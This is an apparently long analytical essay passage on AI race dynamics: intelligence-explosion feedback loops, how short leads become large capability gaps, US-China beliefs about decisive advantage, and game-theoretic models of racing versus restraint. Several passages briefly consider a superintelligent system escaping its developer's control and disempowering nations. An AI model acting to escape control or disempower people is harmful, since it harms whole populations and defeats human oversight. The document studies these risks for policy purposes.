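A nuclear power that falls behind in AI could protect its deterrent with decoys and better hiding places, but only if it had time. The leading AI developers are now a few months ahead of their nearest followers. A lead this short would hardly matter in most industries, but it may matter more in AI because AI can help build its own successor, which could let a developer extend a small lead.

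In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and those could do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that this process would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

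### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development. It could improve software, such as the algorithms and training methods that developers run on chips they already own. It could also design better chips, and eventually help manufacture more of them. An intelligence explosion might involve software alone, software and chip design, or all three.

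The loops run at different speeds. Ord estimates that a developer might improve the tools around a model in seconds and its main training process in months, while replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. The software loop is the most worrying for an agreement, because one company could run it inside its existing data centres. A boom in chip production would need suppliers in many countries, and rivals would probably see it coming.

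In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Refinements after training add roughly another factor of three. Together these gains are equivalent to increasing computation at least thirtyfold every year. Once AI can do researchers' work, total research effort should therefore grow much faster than it ever has.

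### Does each improvement speed up the next?

More research effort doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the remaining problems may get harder. Economists often write the growth of AI capability, A, as

rate of growth = kAʳ,

where k is a constant. If r is 1, capability doubles at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

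When the number of chips is fixed, one common model gives r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help, allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. With invented values of 0.7 for λ and 0.5 for β, each doubling would take 13 per cent less time than the last. If β were 0.9, each would take 15 per cent longer.

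The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that belief in an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that any step AI can't speed up will hold back the rest, and that hardware will run into physical limits. He adds that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider Thorstad's paper perhaps the strongest sceptical case.

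Ord's discussion of chess weakens that last objection. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so each fixed rise multiplies a program's odds of beating a given player by the same factor. Linear progress in rating is therefore exponential progress in those odds.

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a project takes ten months and AI reduces nine of them to almost nothing, the project still takes a month. Ord makes a related point about the time the loop needs for one full turn, which he calls the generation time. In a simple model from 1985, computers double in speed after two years. AI researchers running on them then achieve the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But designing and training a model always takes some time. If no turn could take less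 than three months, the pace would settle at one doubling every three months, which would still be a sixteenfold gain each year.

Ord considers it plausible that progress will accelerate for a while, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers were divided over the argument that AI that did nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct.

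### How a few months become a large gap

Suppose two developers each double their AI's capability every d months, and one is L months ahead. The leader's AI is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower's.

| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 9 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 512 times |

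The follower in the second row is always six months behind, but the size of the capability gap depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a real example, comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. It measures capability by the length of the software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long.

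The ratio also depends on which quantity is doubling. A six-month lead amounts to a factor of 2.1 in task length at Mozilla's rate for closed models, but a factor of about 5.5 in computation at the thirtyfold annual rate above. Neither figure measures the leader's advantage in military power.

In the table, both sides move at the same pace. A feedback loop would speed up the leader before the follower. In an invented example, both sides start out doubling their capability every six months, and the leader is six months ahead. At month 0, the leader's AI becomes good enough to take over research, and its capability starts to double every month. The follower reaches the same point at month 6. Progress in the example stops at 64 times the month 0 level, because Ord expects growth to flatten eventually.

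| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 3 | 8 | 0.7 | 11 times |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 times |
| 9 | 64 | 8 | 8 times |
| 12 | 64 | 64 | None |

The leader is at least eight times as capable for more than six months before the follower catches up. With a higher ceiling, the leader would stay 64 times as capable for longer. A follower with fewer chips might also accelerate less, or never reach the point where AI can take over research.

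### Time to turn a model into a weapon

The leader would still have to do something useful with its advantage before it faded. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science most, and to help less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Developing most weapons also requires such experiments.

People would also remain slow to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technological and political changes squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A government in that position might fail to respond to a rival's breakthrough, but the rival's generals would have just as little time to work out how to use it.

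Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that military power will depend on drone production, combat data and institutions willing to change, as well as on AI. The United States has the leading AI industry, but in December 2025 its defence department planned to raise production to only 300,000 military drones by 2027. Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026. A six-month window could be long enough for a devastating cyberattack but is very short for building a fleet of submarine-hunting drones.

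### Has the loop started?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of capabilities since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The article also gives METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

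The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to improve on than messy practical work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers speed up.

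A doubled pace becomes an explosion only if the pace keeps rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached yet.

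Even the developer may recognise the change late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How far behind are the followers?

If the leader alone had sped up, its followers should be falling further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by counting the days since a public closed model first matched each major open model's benchmark score. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At release, Kimi had been 64 days behind and Ergo 175, compared with 130 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at its release in early 2025.

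The lag in days has therefore not clearly grown, but the same lag means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. At Mozilla's rate for closed models, capability grows by a factor of about 1.5 in 93 days. If it doubled every month, it would grow by a factor of about 8 in that time.

These comparisons cover only public models, and companies may have much better ones they have not released. The gap also varies by skill. Open models trail by six to seven months in cyber operations, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed, so a single set of tests can mislead.

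China is much further behind in chips than in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment at one of China's largest AI data centres to estimate its power capacity, then combined this with figures for Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site had computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, had about 14 times as much.

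Two buildings are too few to compare two countries, but the gap in chip production is also large. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies have made up some of the shortage by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, put this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site.

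### How followers catch up

Renting is only one way followers have stayed close. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that Chinese companies also used smuggled chips and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, lets a follower copy some of that model's abilities without access to the model itself.

Published research and open models spread knowledge even more widely. The website Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models and datasets. Staff also take their experience with them when they change employers, and a country can lose its position when they move abroad. Ferguson notes that about a million people, including many skilled engineers, left Russia within months of its invasion of Ukraine, and he thinks Russia now lags badly in every part of the AI industry.

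In the growth model above, research effort is the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently AI uses them. Stealing a model improves the thief's efficiency but doesn't give it more chips, so a leader with more chips could keep an advantage despite the theft. Rendall and colleagues mention the opposing view, that stealing models would make any advantage short-lived.

All of these channels also take time. If a thief needs two months to put a stolen model to work, the leader will by then have a model 1.3 times as capable at Mozilla's rate for closed models, or 4 times as capable if capability doubles every month. Theft would still help a lot if the stolen model could do AI research, because the thief could then start its own loop of AI improving AI.

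### Could the leader keep rivals from catching up?

A leader could use its advantage to close these channels by guarding its models and researchers, cutting off the supply of chips, or sabotaging its rivals' data centres. The United States has begun with the mildest of these measures. In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind as a result, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Parekh puts the gap before these measures at three to six months.

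At Mozilla's rate for closed models, a nine-month lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of about 3. That lead would be commercially valuable but probably not militarily decisive, unless progress becomes much faster. The restrictions also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, in which Huawei now has a central role.

To block its rivals permanently, the leader would probably need sabotage or force, and would have to use it while they could still retaliate. States may hesitate to attack a nuclear power's AI programme, but Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war if it could see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. The period in which the leader could use its advantage might therefore be the most dangerous one for the leader too.

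### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a window of this kind between its first atomic test, in July 1945, and the first Soviet one, on 29 August 1949. The CIA's best guess had been that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb until mid-1953.

Espionage shortened the American lead in nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy of it. But Soviet engineers still needed uranium, a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, much as a government that steals an AI model still needs chips.

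The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into dominance, partly because it had few bombs. It had 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 an American military study, the Harmon report, concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself bring surrender or stop Soviet forces from advancing rapidly into western Europe. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

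American leaders were also reluctant to start another world war against a recent ally. In 1946 they proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and give up its own programme first, and it refused.

Unlike an atomic bomb, a trained AI model may help to build its successor. Its developer can also copy it onto as many chips as the developer has, whereas each new bomb needed more plutonium. AI could also quicken the pace, and if it made every step ten times faster, the equivalent of the four-year US nuclear monopoly would last about five months.

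After Hiroshima, every government also knew that the bomb worked, whereas a state might keep an AI breakthrough secret. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1945, while China has hundreds today. A leader in AI might therefore have a much greater technical advantage than the United States had in 1945 and still find it more dangerous to use.

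## Do the American and Chinese governments believe in a decisive AI lead?

James Fearon may be right that AI will never free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, but the leaders who would have to sign an AI treaty may not agree with him. A government that wrongly expects a rival's lead to be decisive will still see compliance as a risk to its survival. It may refuse to sign, or insist on inspections that its rival won't accept.

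In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller makes a similar point about preventive attack, arguing that the pace and effects of AI matter less for stability than what leaders believe about them. The collection's editors call this a distinction between strategic reality and strategic perception. Mueller finds some comfort in most leaders' reluctance to take large gambles when they consider going to war. But the same caution would discourage them from signing a treaty that might ruin them, so a mistaken fear too weak to cause a war could still block an agreement.

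In the earlier worked example, a state that believes a secret cheater has a 40 per cent chance of winning outright must be 74 per cent sure that its partner is honest, whatever the true chance is.

An agreement can fail even if only one government believes that an AI lead would be decisive. Suppose one government thinks secret cheating has an even chance of winning outright. It expects an average payoff of 3.2 per round from cheating and 3 from complying, so it will cheat a partner it knows to be honest. If the partner understands this, it won't sign, even if it is sure the cheating would fail.

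### American documents, slogans and advice

The strongest official call for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot bind it or the president. In 2024 the commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. The original Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so the comparison suggests that coming second would be dangerous. But the commission could also have meant only that the government should urgently spend a great deal of public money.

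The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, carries the president's authority. In it, the administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The opening page describes the prize as the power to set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and compares the contest to the space race. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon but kept its territory and its ability to defend itself. The administration also speaks of "global AI dominance", but dominating the AI industry is different from using AI to dominate other states. The plan is mostly about ordinary competition, although the stakes are high and partly military.

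In a White House memo, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The accusation implies that the American lead is valuable but that theft could shorten it, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent advantage.

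President Trump's own remarks are bolder and vaguer. In September 2026 he said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Taken literally, the slogan describes a decisive lead, but he didn't say what the winner would win or what would happen to the loser. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. These views are compatible, because someone could think that AI will overpower a rival without escaping its owner's control. But they are weak evidence that he has considered what a superintelligent system could do.

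The best evidence of what American security experts think is *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that drew on interviews with 18 people. Most were former senior officials or leaders of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and the paper lists none of them as a serving official at the White House or the Pentagon. None of the interviewees was confident they could predict how AI would affect international security.

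Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, described the problem as "massive uncertainty", with leaders hearing from some people that AI will end the human race and from others that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thought the military effect of AI would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed it. He compared a military that can't absorb it to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, came closer to describing a decisive lead. He said whoever quietly used AI to achieve fusion power or a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world".

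Pruet and colleagues explain that this disagreement matters because, as in Powell's model, a country that is behind has much more reason to attack if AI brings a decisive advantage suddenly than if its benefits grow gradually with investment. AI might also be "spiky", with extraordinary abilities in a few areas such as cyber operations and ordinary ones elsewhere.

Officials who are unsure whether an AI lead would be decisive may find an agreement almost as hard to accept as officials who are convinced it would be. The table uses the payoffs from the earlier example. A "mild" defeat leaves the loser with 0 in every later round, and a "ruinous" defeat leaves it with −10.

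| What a government believes about secret cheating | Confidence in its partner needed if defeat is mild | If defeat is ruinous |
|---|---|---|
| It can never win outright | 6% | 6% |
| One chance in five that it wins 60% of the time, otherwise never | 15% | 52% |
| An even chance that it wins 60% of the time, otherwise never | 42% | 86% |
| It certainly wins 60% of the time | No level is enough | No level is enough |

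In the second row, officials think there is an 80% chance that cheating could never win. If defeat would be ruinous, they still need to be more than 50% confident that their partner won't cheat. Advocates of an AI treaty therefore can't assume that governments sceptical of a decisive lead will sign. Those governments would have to be very sceptical, or have some other protection against being cheated.

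The uncertainty also makes governments' current behaviour a poor predictor of what they will do later. Pruet and colleagues warn that the uncertainty may be producing inaction and a "false stability", because governments put off expensive responses until they know more. A dramatic demonstration of AI's capabilities might change many officials' minds at once.

### What Chinese officials and companies have said

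Chinese officials mostly describe AI as a field for development and shared governance. In May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The following month *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, opposed an "AI Iron Curtain" in a commentary and called for competition and cooperation to coexist. The South China Morning Post's *World does not want AI Iron Curtain, China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* described the commentary as one of Beijing's clearest statements on how AI fits into relations with the United States. At the September summit, Xi said AI must develop under human control.

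Chinese state media and commentators have been more competitive. Asia Times reported that, before the September summit, some claimed Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to China's AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, and predicted that tighter American controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Someone who expected the first superintelligent system to settle everything would put little weight on such partnerships, so these commentators seem to have in mind a long contest for markets and influence, in which a country that is behind can catch up.

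Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, concluded that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, judging by its public words and behaviour. They also noted that neither country had imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies even let anyone download some of their best models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government that thought such models were crucial to military dominance would probably stop this. But the most advanced American models are better, so China may think it is giving away little that its main rival needs.

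Some Chinese companies sound much more ambitious. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that treated AGI as the starting point and superintelligence as the goal. In its last stage, AI would improve itself, as in the software feedback loop described earlier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has made AGI his company's goal.

These plans show that leading Chinese businesspeople take superintelligence seriously and feel free to talk about it in public, but not that the government shares the goal, let alone that it expects the first country to build it to dominate the others. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it had a commercial reason to promise customers and investors an enormous future for AI. American companies' forecasts should be treated with the same caution when they are used as evidence of what Washington believes.

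Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and concentrate on spying on American research, if they expected to make better use of AGI afterwards. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Either view would make an American lead less frightening to them, although Mueller presents both as possibilities rather than as Chinese policy.

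### Would China expect to be disempowered?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He defines almost total disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power entirely or China ceasing to be a great power.

His main reason is the feedback loop described earlier, which could give the United States time to interfere with Chinese projects and build up its economy and armed forces. He also expects China to follow American progress closely, because it has capable spies and American companies have weak security. Unless progress was extremely sudden, Chinese leaders would have months or years to notice what was happening.

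Delaney also gives reasons for doubt. China could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can develop into superintelligence. And even if Chinese spies reported accurately on American laboratories, their government might not foresee the military consequences, because spying cannot reveal the effects of a technology that nobody has used.

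The 70 per cent is one researcher's judgement about the future, based partly on his expectation that Chinese awareness of AI will grow greatly in the coming years, so it doesn't mean that most Chinese leaders hold this view today. Delaney then estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that such a fear would lead China to delay American AI by at least six months through cyberattacks, sabotage or force. Multiplying the two gives a 42 per cent chance that China would both fear disempowerment and succeed in causing such a delay.

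One of his reasons gives more hope for a treaty. If the United States lost control of a superintelligent system, the system might disempower China too. Chinese leaders could therefore fear American superintelligence without believing that Washington could ever use it as a weapon. The United States would share that danger, and a government that understood this would have less reason to cheat. If China instead fears American domination, the United States would gain what China lost, and the temptation to cheat would remain.

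### What governments can hide

Public statements are a poor guide to how leaders assess a new weapon. In September 1946, Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. A year earlier, he had ordered a crash programme to build one. A leader has good reason to play down a weapon that his rival has and he doesn't, both to discourage the rival from making threats with it and to hide his effort to catch up.

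Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether it is doing the same with AI. Speeches, newspaper commentaries and company plans can't show what Xi's advisers tell him in private, whether the armed forces have a secret programme, or how officials would react to clear signs of an intelligence explosion in the United States. A huge programme would need many chips and a lot of electricity, so the absence of a visible race is better evidence against such a programme than against a growing belief that China needs one.

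American intentions are easier to study than Chinese ones, because American officials publish more, leak more and argue in public. But classified assessments may differ from the published plans, and a president can overrule both. Officials in the same government may also disagree, in which case "the government believes" means whichever view prevails when somebody has to decide.

### Who gains from talk of a race?

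Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI and global risk at Cambridge, argues that the supposed race to superintelligence is largely an American story, and that the idea of China racing for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think that some of these people believe the story and that others may be deliberately inflating the threat. They say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the policy exaggerated a foreign danger.

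AI companies benefit if the country seems to be in a race, because regulation then looks like a handicap and public support for them looks like national defence. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Both would help his company. Mueller adds that AI companies and their supporters have strong reasons to oversell the technology, because doing so attracts investment, and that the US government has a small voice by comparison. He advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate AI's military potential when its rival already feels insecure.

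But a self-interested claim may still be true, since a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is accurate. Companies' interests also differ. A chipmaker with Chinese customers, for example, loses business when Washington treats chips as weapons. And Alibaba's roadmap shows that a Chinese company is also promoting superintelligence as a goal, though Wu didn't present it as a way to dominate other countries.

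Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore gives good reason to discount American companies' claims about Chinese ambitions, but it can't settle whether an AI lead would be decisive. Those claims may also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

### What their agreements and chip policies suggest

The two governments published almost identical accounts of what they agreed on AI in September. The Chinese account, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), lists AI seventh. The countries agreed to hold an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as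 possible.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American version and the Chinese State Council's. The American version refers to "Super Intelligence" instead of AI and promises the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. Neither text requires a government to report an incident or sets a date for opening the channel.

Each country remains free to train larger models, buy more chips, hand AI research over to AI and develop cyberweapons in secret. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November goes a little further, because it concerns how armed forces use AI. But a state that kept people involved in military decisions could still use AI to find its rival's missile submarines, as long as a person gave the order to attack them.

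A dialogue and an incident channel are weak evidence of whether either government expects a decisive lead. They require governments to give up almost nothing, and even bitter rivals want to avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, then kept building nuclear missiles for decades. If the American and Chinese governments had accepted limits that required real sacrifices, that would have been much better evidence that they weren't afraid of being exploited.

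Chip policy is better evidence of what the US government believes, because restricting exports gives up sales and allowing them may strengthen a rival. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently tried to win a race. An administration that was sure AI would soon decide the balance of power would be very unlikely to let its main rival buy the hardware.

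In November 2026, however, the administration moved against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of rented chips. A government that didn't believe in a decisive lead might do the same, to keep a rival from using the chips to improve its ordinary weapons or help its companies compete. Together, the sales and the restrictions look more like the policy of a government that is undecided, or divided between people who want to sell chips and people who want to withhold them.

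Chinese leaders may interpret this record less generously. Mueller warns that when a country's words and actions conflict, foreign governments usually give more weight to the actions. He adds that they can nearly always find something to confirm their suspicions. An official in Beijing who already fears American domination can point to the November restrictions and ignore the H200 sales. Alibaba's roadmap can likewise confirm an American official's suspicions of China, even though Chinese companies give models away.

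## When is racing rational in models of AI competition?

A government that expects a rival's AI lead to be decisive has a reason to race. But if it lost control of its own system, the disaster could ruin both the winner and the loser of the race. Several researchers have modelled how a rational state or company would weigh these two risks. Four of their models lead to quite different conclusions about when to race, mostly because their assumptions differ about what the winner gains, what happens to the loser and how much danger both sides share.

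### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest of the four models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

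A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e measures hostility. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win, which raises its expected payoff by se/μ per unit of safety given up. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 1/n per unit, where n is the number of teams. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.

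| Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving the hostility removes the danger in the first column. Adding teams increases the danger, and five fully hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability have an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Information also raises the risk in both rows, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

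In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team can decline to build AI, and a fully hostile team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Such a team has nothing to lose by risking a disaster if it expects to lose the race. This makes the model a poor guide for a government that considers extinction worse than coming second.

### When the prize outweighs the danger

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the danger as a separate penalty. In their model, from the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B.

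If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, representing loss of control, misuse or war, when AGI arrives.

| | Partner keeps to the baseline | Partner accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps to the baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

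Against a careful partner, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, and loses c. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than this gain, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 2.

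| What the country and its partner do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Only the country accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only the partner accelerates | 3 | 1 |

When c is 1, accelerating is better whatever the partner does. When c is 3, accelerating is worse if the partner holds back, but a country that expects its partner to accelerate should still do so, because it will lose the 3 anyway. Restraint is better if the probability that the partner will hold back is at least (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which is 67 per cent here. If c were 10, the threshold would be 20 per cent.

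Abraham and colleagues assume that B, the value of AGI to the country that finishes second, is positive. If a rival's lead is decisive, B could be far below zero. With B at −10 instead of 2, accelerating alone would be worth 5, and a danger of 3 would no longer be enough to prevent a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What repetition changes

AGI arrives only once, so the usual repeated game fits this race poorly. Abraham and colleagues instead let the countries choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives. Each round has a probability p of passing without AGI, and both countries benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and ordinary AI brings large benefits under restraint.

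Suppose that these interim earnings are the same whatever the countries do, and that if one accelerates, the other notices after one round and both accelerate from then on. Their condition for restraint then simplifies to

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

The cheater's head start helps only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, but both countries will eventually lose c from the race that cheating starts. When p is 0.9, an agreement can hold if c exceeds 0.2, so the example with c = 1, which was a Prisoner's Dilemma when played once, can now support one. When p is 0.2, c would have to exceed 1.6, so the agreement fails.

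Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed, but it would probably fall as AGI came closer. If both countries expected restraint to collapse near the end, the threat of a later race would deter neither of them, and the agreement could unravel much earlier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents another two-country model with a related condition. An agreement between equals holds only if the lead a cheater would need for a decisive advantage is long enough.

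### When disaster is worse than defeat

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C in a catastrophe. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (it doesn't matter who wins) to 1 (the winner takes everything). C can be any size, so a catastrophe can be much worse than losing.

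In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, while a state that pauses and still wins never does. The 15 per cent is their judgement, made after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one of them, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Each state's chance of winning also depends on two other numbers. The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead, and the uncertainty, σ, is how weakly capability and speed determine the result. If both states follow the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, so racing raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent for a state that is level with its paused rival.

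A state should pause alongside a paused rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

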